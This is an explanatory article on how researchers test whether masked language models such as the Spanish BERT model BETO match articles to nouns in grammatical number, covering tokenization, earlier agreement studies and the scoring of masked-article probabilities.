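# Testing number agreement between articles and nouns in masked language models

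## Grammatical number, articles and masked language models

Number agreement means that two words in a sentence must both be singular or both be plural. In Spanish, the article changes with the noun, so "the woman" is *la mujer* and "the women" is *las mujeres*. A masked language model is trained to restore hidden words from the text on both sides of them. To test it on number agreement, researchers can hide the article before *mujeres* and check whether the model gives a higher probability to *las* or to *la*. They use such tests to study what a model has learned about grammar from ordinary text, and whether it has learned something general about plurals or only many separate words. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (Arnett, Rivière and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to a Spanish model called BETO.

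### Number in Spanish nouns and articles

Spanish nouns, like English ones, have a singular and a plural form. A noun that ends in a vowel normally adds *-s* (*mano*, "hand", becomes *manos*), and a noun that ends in a consonant adds *-es* (*papel*, "paper", becomes *papeles*). Some nouns also change their spelling in the plural. Bowdoin College's *Práctica del plural*, a grammar page for students, lists *lápiz* ("pencil"), which becomes *lápices*, with *z* changing to *c*, and *reacción*, which becomes *reacciones* and loses its written accent.

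The ending of a Spanish noun is a good guide to its number, but a few nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural. "Monday" is *el lunes* and "Mondays" is *los lunes*; *la crisis* becomes *las crisis*. Only the article shows the number in these phrases, so a test that hides the article of *lunes* has no single right answer unless something else in the sentence shows the number. A singular noun can also end in *s*, such as *interés* ("interest"), whose plural is *intereses*.

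The article must also match its noun in gender. Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, and for most things the assignment is arbitrary. For example, the word for "table" is feminine and the word for "paper" is masculine. Two genders and two numbers give four forms of the definite article ("the") and four of the indefinite ("a", or "some" in the plural).

| | Masculine singular | Masculine plural | Feminine singular | Feminine plural |
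|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | *el papel* | *los papeles* | *la mujer* | *las mujeres* |
| Indefinite | *un papel* | *unos papeles* | *una mujer* | *unas mujeres* |

Each of the eight forms is either singular or plural, so *las* alone shows that the noun is plural. The forms mark gender slightly less consistently. The University of Trieste's *Artículos determinados e indeterminados* explains that feminine nouns beginning with a stressed *a* take *el* and *un* in the singular, so "the wing" is *el ala* but "the wings" is *las alas*. Even there, *el* is still singular. Spanish has a ninth form, the neuter *lo*, but it never precedes a noun. Because the article marks both gender and number, comparing *la* with *los* would mix the two, whereas *la* and *las* differ only in number.

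The English article "the" can't be used to test number agreement, because it has the same form in "the woman" and "the women". A model can restore a missing "the" correctly without using the noun's number. English does mark number on many verbs ("the woman walks", "the women walk"), so the first agreement tests for neural language models, which used English sentences, tested the verb.

### Morphemes and memorised words

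A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that has a meaning or a grammatical function. *Mujeres* consists of two morphemes, the stem *mujer* and the plural ending *-es*. *Morphological evaluation of subwords vocabulary used by BETO language model* (García-Sierra, Fernández-Pampillón Cesteros and Ortega-Martín, 2024) divides *adecuadas*, the feminine plural of "suitable", into four morphemes, *adecu*, *ad*, *a* and *s*, of which only *s* marks number.

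A learner can know that *mujeres* is plural in two ways. It may have stored the whole word, along with the fact that it goes with *las*, much as English speakers have to store "children". Or it may know that *-es* at the end of a noun usually marks a plural, and work out the answer from the word's parts. Arnett and colleagues point out that psycholinguists have long asked how much of language people store as whole words and how much comes from rules that extend to new ones.

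For a familiar noun such as *mujeres*, both kinds of knowledge lead to the same article, so a correct choice doesn't show which kind the learner used. A noun the learner has never met can show the difference, because somebody who knows only stored forms has no basis for choosing an article, whereas somebody who knows the plural ending can still choose *los* or *las* over *el* or *la*. A fluent speaker may well have both kinds of knowledge, remembering *mujeres* as a unit while still being able to form the plural of a newly coined word.

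### How a masked language model fills a gap

The best-known masked language model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (2018). They took the idea from the cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from 1953. When such a model receives *las mujeres* with the article hidden, it tries to predict the missing word from *mujeres*.

First, a program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start of the input and another at the end. The experimenter then replaces the token *las* with a special mask token, which shows that a token is missing but not which one.

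The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. (A third vector distinguishes two texts supplied together, and is the same for every token in a single phrase.) The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at all positions, to the left and to the right, so information from *mujeres* can reach the gap in front of it. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

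After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the masked position to compute a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, converts the scores to probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here *w* is the entry being scored, and the denominator sums over every entry *v* in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The model assigns some probability to *las* and *la*, but also to *dos* ("two"), *muchas* ("many"), punctuation marks and word fragments that would make no sense in the gap. The output therefore ranks the whole vocabulary, and an experimenter can read off the probabilities of the two articles of interest.

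Training uses the same procedure on a huge scale. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the token positions at random for prediction. They put the mask token at 80% of these positions and a random token at 10%, and left the original in place at the remaining 10%. They used this mixture because the mask token never occurs when people later adapt the model to other tasks, and they did not want the model to depend on it. After each batch of guesses, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the original tokens. Nobody labels nouns as plural, so if the model comes to treat *mujeres* as plural, that is because doing so improved its guesses about neighbouring words.

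BETO follows this design with Spanish text. Cañete, Chaperon and colleagues (2023), in *Spanish pre-trained BERT model and evaluation data*, trained it on about 3 billion words from Wikipedia, United Nations and government journals, subtitles, news stories and other sources. It has 110 million parameters, the same as the smaller BERT. Cañete and colleagues departed from the original recipe by using whole-word masking, which selects every piece of a word whenever it selects one. This matters for plurals because the model rarely has to guess a plural ending while the stem is visible. Instead, it has to guess whole words from their neighbours, including articles from nouns and nouns from articles.

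A model that predicts the next word, such as a GPT model, can use only the text to the left of the gap, so it would have to choose the article before the noun appeared.

### How words become tokens

A model works with pieces of words because ordinary text contains far too many different words for a list of 30,000. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, counted 1.75 million distinct word forms in a German text of about 100 million words. Splitting the text into single characters would solve this problem but make it more than five times as long. Their compromise, byte pair encoding, needed 63,000 units and lengthened the text by only 12%.

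The method starts with each word as a string of characters. It counts all pairs of adjacent symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and repeats. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", it learns units including "low" and "est", which together form the unseen word "lowest". Frequent words eventually become single symbols, while rare words remain in pieces. The method chooses units by frequency, without using meaning or grammar.

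Once the vocabulary exists, BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, uses it to split new text from left to right. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what is left, until it reaches the end. The prefix "##" marks a piece that continues a word, so "johanson" may be split into "johan" and "##son".

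This rule leaves some Spanish plurals whole and splits others. *Mujeres* is common enough to have its own entry in BETO's vocabulary, so the tokenizer leaves it whole. *Naranjas* ("oranges") has no entry, but *naranja* does, so the tokenizer produces naranja + ##s. This is a morphemic segmentation, meaning that the split falls between stem and ending. *Neuronas* ("neurons") becomes neuro + ##nas, because *neuro* is the longest match from the left and the remaining *nas* also has an entry. This split falls inside the stem, and the plural *-s* shares a token with the stem's last two letters. The last two examples come from Arnett and colleagues, who found that the plurals BETO keeps whole are on average more frequent than those it splits.

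García-Sierra and colleagues examined more broadly how well BETO's tokens match Spanish morphemes. The match is uneven even for a single suffix, such as the noun-forming *-ción* (roughly English "-tion"). *Población* ("population") is a single token, so its suffix is not separated. *Oscilación* is split into oscila + ##ción, which separates the suffix, but *perduración* is split into perd + ##uración. In a test set of some 1,400 words, the tokenizer split only 14.5% exactly into their morphemes. Missing vocabulary entries explain only part of this mismatch. BETO's vocabulary contains about 73% of the Spanish suffixes on the researchers' list, yet in the words they checked that contain a suffix, the suffix was a separate token in only 14% of cases.

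Those figures understate how often plural endings are separated correctly. The researchers counted a word as correct only if every boundary was right, and they treated the gender vowel as a separate morpheme. By that standard, naranja + ##s would probably fail because the *a* of *naranja* should stand apart, even though the split isolates the plural ending. The relevant boundary for number agreement is the one before *-s* or *-es*, but this is often missing too. For example, BETO's tokenizer divides *decoraciones* ("decorations") into *decora* and *ciones*.

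Cañete and colleagues write that they built BETO's vocabulary with byte pair encoding and split words with WordPiece. García-Sierra and colleagues consider this combination unlikely and argue, from the kinds of errors they found, that WordPiece was used for both. The disagreement matters little here, because in either case the pieces in the vocabulary depend on frequency and words are split with WordPiece.

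### What a correct article leaves open

Tokenization matters to the agreement test because the model receives each token as the number of its vocabulary entry, not as letters. Although *mujer* and *mujeres* look related, they are separate entries, and before training they are no more connected than *mujer* and *papel*. The model can learn to link them only from the contexts in which they occur. In *naranjas*, the second token, ##s, recurs in many other plurals, so the model can learn to associate that token with the plural. The association would be imperfect, since Spanish also puts *-s* on verbs (*hablas*, "you speak"). *Neuronas* has no separate plural token, so the model must infer its number from ##nas or from the combination of the two tokens.

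A model's preference for *las* before *mujeres* could have several explanations. The two words might simply have occurred together often in the training text. The model might instead have learned to classify nouns as singular or plural, and classified *mujeres* as plural without relying on its spelling. Or it might have learned that the ending *-es* marks the plural, in which case the preference should extend to plural nouns with that ending that never occurred in training.

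*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, lists fill-in-the-gap tests among the popular ways of studying what the model has learned. It also reports that in one set of experiments BERT's predictions did not change when the experimenter shuffled the words of a sentence or removed its subject. A model can therefore make a correct prediction using less grammar than a person would, so picking the right article does not by itself show what a masked language model has learned about the noun.

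## From Linzen's agreement sentences to a masked word

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used English subject-verb agreement to test whether a network that receives a sentence as a plain string of words can learn a rule that depends on the sentence's structure. One of their examples is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". *Keys* is the cue, the word that carries the number, and *are* is the target, the word that must match it. *Cabinet* is an attractor, a noun between the cue and the target whose number differs from the cue's. A network that matched every verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose *is* here.

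### Wikipedia sentences sorted by attractors

Linzen and colleagues built their test from Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cutting each one off just before the verb. The network had to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural, and the original sentence supplied the answer. Because the procedure needs no human labelling, it produced about 1.35 million items. They trained the network on 9% of the items and tested it on 90%, because difficult sentences are rare and a small test set would have contained too few.

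The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that carries information forward. Each word entered the network as an arbitrary code without its letters, so the network could not use the *-s* of *keys*. The researchers replaced rare words with part-of-speech labels, which show whether a noun is singular or plural, but this affected only 7.1% of the subjects. After training, the direction in which the network's word vectors varied most separated singular nouns from plural ones almost perfectly. A network can therefore learn which nouns are plural from the words around them, without using their spelling.

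Overall, the network made errors on only 0.83% of the test items, but most items were easy. A second network that received only the common nouns of each sentence made errors on just 4.2% of them. English subjects are usually close to their verbs, so a model can score well above 90% with almost no knowledge of grammar.

Linzen and colleagues therefore sorted the items by the number of attractors, using only sentences in which all the nouns between subject and verb had the same number. The error rate rose from 4.1% with one attractor to 17.6% with four. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would have failed on all of these sentences, and the network that received only nouns had an error rate of up to 84% with four attractors. The full network must have used the other words to identify the subject. It relied heavily on explicit markers of structure. With a single attractor, its error rate was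 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when a relative clause began with a word such as *that*, and 25% when that word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

All these results come from a network trained directly on the singular-or-plural task. Language models don't get such training, so the researchers also trained an LSTM to predict the next word, and counted an item as correct if the network gave the right verb form, such as *writes* rather than *write*, the higher probability. This network got 6.78% of the sentences wrong, eight times as many as the directly trained one, and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Even a Google language model with about a billion parameters got 28.5% of sentences with one attractor wrong, compared with 32.6% for the small network. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn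 this kind of agreement from word prediction alone.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They tested their own next-word LSTM on the same Wikipedia items, using a larger network than Linzen's and carefully tuned training settings. It made far fewer errors than the Google model and came close to the network trained directly on number. This result is relevant to masked language models because they also learn only by predicting words.

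### Nonsense sentences and hand-written pairs

In natural sentences, a model can also use meaning to find the right verb. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose *bark* because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, Gulordava and colleagues made nonsense sentences, which are grammatical but have no sensible meaning. They replaced every content word in a sentence with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where *finds* must still be singular to match *stays*.

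In such a sentence neither form of the target is a likely continuation, and the models never ranked either one first in the whole vocabulary. The test works only because it compares the two forms with each other. Accuracy fell from 81% on the original sentences to 74% on the nonsense ones in English, and from 92% to 86% in Italian. The accuracy of Italian speakers who did the same task also fell, from 95% to 88%. The Italian items included 14 sentences in which the model had to choose the number of a noun after a determiner (an article or a similar word) and one or more adjectives. The LSTM got 99% of these right in their original form and 92% as nonsense.

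Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, instead wrote their own sentences. They filled templates with short lists of words to make about 350,000 pairs, such as "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "The farmer near the parents smile". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. With templates, researchers can test many examples of rare constructions and vary one thing at a time. An LSTM trained on next-word prediction scored 94% on the simplest sentences ("The author laughs"), but 57% when a prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, and 50%, which is chance, when an object relative clause did ("The farmer that the parents love swims"). People scored 96%, 85% and 85% on the same three types of sentence.

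Even on the simplest sentences, the LSTM's accuracy depended on the verb. It was 100% for *is* and *are* but only 60% for *swims*. If the LSTM had learned one general rule, its accuracy would not vary so much. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the LSTM had learned less about whether rare verbs are singular or plural, or that its probabilities are less reliable for unlikely words.

### Masking the verb in BERT

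These tests all suit models that read from left to right. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted them to BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a gap. He gave BERT the complete sentence with the verb replaced by the mask token, as in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", and compared the scores for *is* and *are* there. He used the scores from before the softmax, which doesn't affect the outcome because the softmax preserves their order. The Spanish article test follows the same procedure.

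BERT fills one mask with one token, so it cannot produce a verb that its tokenizer splits. Goldberg therefore dropped every item in which either form of the verb was missing from the vocabulary, which removed 680 of the Wikipedia sentences and 23,368 of the 152,300 template pairs he considered. He also dropped *is* and *are* from the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences, because the words after these verbs often show whether the subject is singular or plural. In "The key is a tool", for example, "a tool" fits only a singular subject.

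On the Wikipedia sentences, the smaller BERT model chose the right verb 96% or 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. It scored 83% on the English nonsense sentences, where Gulordava's LSTM had scored 74%. On the template pairs, it scored 100% on the simplest sentences, 85% across a prepositional phrase and 89% across an object relative clause, where Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had been at chance. It did worse than the LSTM in a few constructions, scoring 83% compared with the LSTM's 99% on sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles". The larger BERT model was no better overall and was often slightly worse.

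Goldberg had expected BERT to fail, because its only built-in information about word order comes from the position vectors, and he took the results as a sign of real grammatical generalisation. He also warned that the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, since BERT had more training text, received both sides of the sentence and was tested on fewer items. The reduction probably helped BERT, because tokenizers mostly split rarer verbs. Goldberg dropped *swims*, for example, the verb on which Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had done worst.

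### What the words on the right give away

Dropping *is* and *are* removes the most obvious clues to the right of the verb, but not all of them. van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, point out that the position of the gap is also a clue. In "The farmer that the parents love ___", a left-to-right model must work out that the relative clause has ended before it can match the verb to *farmer*. If a masked language model receives the same words followed by the end of the sentence, the gap is the last place where the main verb could be, so the model can match the verb to the main subject without recognising where the relative clause ends.

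Wolf (2019), in *Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"*, reran Goldberg's items without the text after the gap to measure how much that text contributes. The table gives the smaller BERT model's accuracy with and without it.

| Test sentences | Both sides of the gap | Left side only |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one attractor | 97% | 82% |
| Wikipedia, four attractors | 97% | 82% |
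| Nonsense sentences | 83% | 54% |
| Templates, simplest sentences | 100% | 83% |
| Templates, verb after an object relative clause | 89% | 85% |
| Templates, verb inside an object relative clause | 95% | 61% |

BERT's accuracy fell in all six rows, and on the nonsense sentences it fell almost to chance, at 54%. Missing clues may explain the drop, but it could also be because BERT learned from complete text, so a sentence that stops at the gap is unusual input for it, as Wolf notes. The first GPT model, which has about as many parameters but always works from left to right, scored 73% on the nonsense sentences with only the left side, so the left side contained more usable information than BERT's score suggests.

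Van Schijndel and colleagues compared Wolf's left-only scores with those of 125 LSTMs they had trained on between 2 and 80 million words. In seven of the ten template constructions, BERT and GPT did no better than the LSTMs, even though BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words. The comparison is not exact, because the LSTMs were tested only on very common verbs (*is*, *was*, *has* and their plurals) and the two studies computed their scores differently. Still, it suggests that BERT's advantage in Goldberg's test came at least partly from the words after the gap and not only from having learned English grammar better.

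In a test with Spanish articles, the experimenter cannot remove the words after the article, because the noun is one of them. But the others can also show the number. In *las mujeres cansadas llegaron* ("the tired women arrived"), the adjective and the verb are both plural, so a model could choose *las* without using *mujeres*. To test whether the model uses the noun, the experimenter needs sentences in which no other word shows the noun's number.

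Linzen and colleagues note that their test measures two abilities at once, finding the subject and knowing whether it is singular or plural. Finding the right noun is easy when an article stands directly before it, so an article test of this kind depends mainly on whether the model knows the noun's number.

### One pair of forms or many

Goldberg's rule compares two forms of a single word. Two other studies scored many words for the same masked position, and the choice of rule can change the result.

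Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, were concerned that a model might choose the right form because it is frequent or suits the meaning. They therefore averaged the probabilities of all words with the right grammatical features and compared this to the average for all words of the same part of speech with at least one wrong feature. Each item used 1,468 candidate words on average, while Goldberg had used two.

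Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, kept the comparison of two forms but repeated it for hundreds of verbs. They calculated two scores. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the incorrect one. It measures whether the model can apply agreement to any verb. The model-weighted score measures how often the model would produce a correct form if it chose among these verbs according to its own probabilities:

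Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

Both sums run over all the verbs in the list.

Newman and colleagues illustrate the difference with "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" and only two possible verbs, *be* and *exist*. If a model gives *are* a probability of 0.60, *is* 0.10, *exist* 0.10 and *exists* 0.20, it gets *be* right and *exist* wrong.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
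|---|---|---|
| One pair of forms (*be*) | 0.60 is greater than 0.10 | correct |
| Average over all candidates | (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35 is greater than (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 | correct |
| Equally weighted | one verb of two correct | 0.5 |
| Model-weighted | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.7 |

Testing only *be* would miss the error with *exist*. Averaging would miss it too, because the high probability of *are* outweighs the other probabilities. Averaging has another weakness when there are more incorrect candidates than correct ones. Adding a third incorrect verb form with a probability near zero would lower the incorrect average from 0.15 to 0.10, although the model would be no better at agreement. Only the equally weighted score gives the failure on *exist* the same weight as the success on *be*.

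Bacon and Regier applied their rule to almost a million examples from 26 languages. BERT was correct in 94.3% of them, and in more than 90% for each of four kinds of agreement, including agreement between determiner and noun. The languages included Catalan, Portuguese and Italian, but not Spanish. They used a multilingual version of BERT for every language except English. They also masked the noun, whereas the Spanish test masks the article. Masking the noun left other clues to its number in many sentences. In a French phrase with an article and an adjective, for example, both may show the number of the missing noun. Bacon and Regier name this as a limitation, and it means the 94.3% does not measure how well BERT handles agreement with a visible noun.

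Newman and colleagues found that the usual tests, which rely on a few hand-picked verbs, make models look more consistent than they are. In sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", a large BERT model scored 0.89 with the hand-picked verbs but only 0.67 when hundreds of verbs counted equally. When the verbs were weighted by the model's own probabilities, it scored 0.92, so the verbs it was likely to produce were usually correct. The errors were concentrated among verbs with low probabilities. (Wei and colleagues later studied the separate effect of how often a verb occurs in training.) Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT wrongly gave *like* a higher probability than *likes*, but it chose the correct forms *meets*, *encounters* and *sees*, all of which it rated as more probable.

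Newman and colleagues also had to exclude verbs that BERT's tokenizer splits. In these examples, 980 of the 3,562 verbs on their list remained for BERT, so even their broad score doesn't measure performance on most of the rarer verbs.

Spanish has only a few articles, all common, so comparing *la* with *las* leaves out little on the target side. The choice of nouns matters more, since a model that succeeds with a few dozen familiar nouns may still fail with unfamiliar ones.

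### Scoring words of several tokens

An experimenter who needs the probability of a noun such as *naranjas*, which BETO splits into naranja + ##s, cannot drop split words. In a left-to-right model, the probability of a word or a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A masked language model has no equivalent calculation, because it predicts each token from all the others.

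Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. It masks one token at a time, takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original token, and adds up the results:

PLL(W) = Σ_t log P(w_t | all other tokens of W)

The sum is called "pseudo" because it is not the logarithm of the sentence's probability. Salazar and colleagues show the difference with "San Francisco". The left-to-right model GPT-2 scores the phrase at −8.693, the sum of −7.749 for *San* with nothing before it and −0.944 for *Francisco* after *San*. RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, gives −0.006 for *San* when *Francisco* is visible and −1.000 for *Francisco* when *San* is visible, a total of −1.006. The pseudo-log-likelihood measures how well the tokens fit together, so a rare phrase can score well if each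 part makes the other easy to guess.

Salazar and colleagues used this method to test BERT on whole sentences from BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English sentence pairs that covers many grammatical rules. The smaller BERT model chose the grammatical sentence in 84.2% of pairs, compared with 82.6% for GPT-2 and 88.6% for people. On agreement between determiner and noun, as in *this* and *these*, the BERT model scored 97.6% and people 92.2%.

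The method gives misleadingly high scores to words that consist of several tokens. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, use the example of *souvenir*, which BERT's tokenizer splits into so + ##uven + ##ir. Even if *souvenir* is surprising in its sentence, it gets a high score because *so* is easy to guess when ##uven and ##ir are visible. The original method therefore overrates rare words, which tokenizers split most often.

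Their correction masks the token together with all later tokens of the same word. For *las naranjas*, the two methods calculate the noun's score as follows:

- Original: log P(naranja | las, ##s) + log P(##s | las, naranja)
- Corrected: log P(naranja | las) + log P(##s | las, naranja)

In the corrected version, the model has to predict *naranja* while the ending is hidden, so the ending no longer helps it guess the stem. Kauf and Ivanova also tried masking the whole word for every token, but this penalised split words too heavily. With their preferred correction, scores followed word frequency more closely and agreed better with those of GPT-2. The correction had a small effect on BLiMP. The smaller BERT model's overall score rose from 84.2% to 84.7%, and its score for determiners and nouns rose from 97.6% to 98.4%. Its score for subject-verb agreement hardly changed (92.4% and 92.1%), but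 fell to 88.5% when the whole word was masked.

Masking the noun still causes a problem, because the number of masks reveals how many tokens it has. In BETO, *naranja* is one token and *naranjas* is two, so comparing the nouns would also mean comparing one mask with two. Masking the article avoids this because *la* and *las* are both single tokens and can fill the same mask, while the noun stays visible, however many tokens it has.

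### The weight of English, BERT and agreement in the evidence

Many studies have used these methods since 2019. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformer language models such as BERT and GPT. It covers 3,074 results from work that had appeared by the end of July 2025.

Most of this research covers English and a small group of models. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Most articles examine either masked or left-to-right models, and only 13% compare the two. A Spanish model such as BETO therefore belongs to the best-studied family of models, but most of the evidence on that family comes from English.

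Agreement, parts of speech and sentence structure are among the most studied phenomena. Researchers have paid much less attention to rules that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun refers to or how negation works. Agreement is also one of the things models do best. In the BLiMP results that Graichen and colleagues collected, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for most rules that involve meaning, so success at agreement is a poor guide to a model's command of grammar in general.

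The figures for other languages need more caution. Outside the standard benchmarks, the review gathered 1,557 accuracy scores from 113 languages, but a single study supplied 77% of the agreement scores. Accuracy also rose by about seven percentage points with each step on a five-level scale of how much digital material exists for a language. The reviewers add that journals and conferences may favour positive findings, and that models often get worse at agreement with rare or invented words, as Lasri and colleagues found in 2022.

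Graichen and colleagues cite number agreement between determiner and noun as an example of an easy test. A model like BETO should therefore score high overall on *la* and *las*, and differences between kinds of nouns, such as whole and split plurals or familiar and invented words, are more informative.

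## How a masked article is scored against its noun

To test one noun, Arnett and colleagues gave BETO a two-word phrase with the article hidden. For *mujeres*, the four input tokens are a start-of-text marker, the mask token, *mujeres*, and an end-of-text marker. They used only two of the probabilities that BETO computes for the masked position, those of *las* and *la*.

### From two probabilities to an answer

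The two probabilities give one score, the log-odds:

log-odds = ln [P(plural article) / P(singular article)]

Suppose BETO gives *las* a probability of 0.26 before *mujeres* and *la* a probability of 0.005. *Las* is then 52 times as likely as *la*, and the score is the natural logarithm of 52, which is 3.95. These probabilities are illustrative, but 3.95 is also the mean score that Arnett and colleagues report for plural nouns. The table gives two more illustrative cases.

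| Noun | P(*las*) | P(*la*) | Log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mujeres* | 0.26 | 0.005 | 3.95 | right |
| *mujer* | 0.002 | 0.30 | −5.01 | right |
| *naranjas* | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.22 | wrong |

A score above zero means the model prefers the plural article, which is right for a plural noun and wrong for a singular one. Accuracy is the share of nouns whose score has the correct sign. The size of the score shows how strong the preference is, so it can reveal differences between groups of nouns even when the model gets nearly all of them right.

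The log-odds also equals the difference between the model's raw scores for the two articles, *z*(las) − *z*(la), because the softmax divides the exponentials of both scores by the same sum. Researchers sometimes divide all the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. This changes the size of the log-odds but never its sign, so accuracy on the article test doesn't depend on temperature. Models are therefore easier to compare by accuracy than by the size of their log-odds. Results on whole sentences, however, can depend greatly on temperature, according to *More Room for Language* (2024).

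Arnett and colleagues scored each noun twice, once with the definite articles and once with the indefinite ones. Combining them could hide errors. Suppose the model wrongly favors the singular before *mujeres*, giving *unas* 0.02 and *una* 0.03. Adding these to the definite articles would give 0.28 for the plural and 0.035 for the singular, a log-odds of 2.08 in favor of the plural. The model may also have a different baseline preference between singular and plural for each pair. *Una* also means "one" and is far more common than *unas*, since Spanish often has no article where English has "some".

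Both candidate articles must match the noun's gender, so that they differ only in number. For a masculine noun, the candidates are *los* and *el*, or *unos* and *un*.

### Why the article is the hidden word

Both articles are common single tokens, so the experimenter can keep nouns that are rare or split into several tokens. Single-token candidates also avoid a distortion that *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) found when testing large language models on subject-verb agreement. The models were more likely to make a mistake when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one.

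In a two-word phrase, the noun is also the only cue to number, but each noun appears in a single, rather unusual context. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies of English models, found that predictions depend heavily on context and that small changes in wording can alter them. A longer frame could serve as a check, such as *Ana habla de ___ mujeres* ("Ana is talking about the women"). The verb agrees with *Ana*, so the frame is the same for *mujer* and *mujeres*.

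A frame like this also removes an ambiguity. *Notas* can mean "notes" or "you notice", and *la* can be a pronoun, so *la notas* is correct Spanish for "you notice it". The two-word test would mark a model wrong for choosing *la* before *notas*, even though the phrase is grammatical. Other feminine plurals, such as *cuentas* ("accounts" or "you count"), have the same problem.

### Where the threshold belongs

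Zero is a fair threshold only if the model has no general preference for *la* or *las*. Bayes' theorem separates such a preference from the effect of the noun:

ln [P(las | noun) / P(la | noun)] = ln [P(las) / P(la)] + ln [P(noun | las) / P(noun | la)]

The first term on the right is the model's leaning before it has any information about the noun. The second is the evidence from the noun. (BERT makes each prediction separately, so its probabilities need not satisfy the equation exactly.)

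Suppose the model generally assigns *la* three times the probability of *las*, which is a leaning of −1.1. A rare plural noun adds 0.7, and its singular form subtracts 0.7. The plural then scores −0.4, which is wrong, and the singular scores −1.8, which is right, although the evidence for the correct article is equally strong in both cases.

The experimenter can correct for this leaning by replacing the noun with a second mask token, calculating the log-odds of the two articles again, and subtracting the result from the original scores. If the result is −1.1, the corrected scores are 0.7 for the plural and −0.7 for the singular, and both have the correct sign. This baseline is imperfect because the second mask could also stand for a verb or a punctuation mark.

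Another correction uses word frequency. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of Romanian sentence pairs, subtracts from a sentence's log-probability what its tokens would get from their frequency alone, then divides by the number of tokens. For a single masked article, this moves the threshold from zero to the logarithm of the ratio of *las*'s frequency to *la*'s. The correction made little difference to the overall accuracy of RoBERT, a Romanian BERT model, which scored 92.3% on the hand-written pairs with the correction and 92.5% with a plain sum of log-probabilities.

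Paired scoring counts a noun as correct if its plural form has a higher log-odds than its singular form. In the example, −0.4 is higher than −1.8, so the noun passes. This method needs no estimate of the leaning, which is part of both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Paired scoring is lenient, however, since this model would still put *la* before the plural. A stricter rule requires the plural's log-odds to be above zero and the singular's to be below zero. A model that always prefers *la* gets half the individual answers right if half the nouns are singular, but it gets no pair right under the strict rule.

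Arnett and colleagues report accuracies of 97% to 98% with BETO's normal tokenization, but only for plural nouns, so a bias towards plural articles could have raised them. Such a bias can't explain the whole result, because singular nouns generally scored below zero. Its likely effect can be estimated from the plural nouns' scores, which had a mean of 3.95 and a standard deviation of 2.15. If these scores follow a bell curve, about 3% lie below zero and between 8% and 9% lie below 1, so a bias of 1 towards the plural would make five or six percentage points of errors count as correct. The threshold matters more for rare or invented nouns, whose scores may lie closer to zero.

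### Probability outside the two articles

The log-odds depends only on the ratio of the two articles' probabilities, not on their total. Probabilities of 0.26 and 0.005 give 3.95, and so do 0.00052 and 0.00001. In the second case, the model has given almost all the probability to other tokens. Some of these, such as *dos* ("two") or *muchas* ("many"), could be evidence that it treats the noun as plural. If the model distinguishes capital letters, it may also give *Las* a higher probability than *las* at the start of a text.

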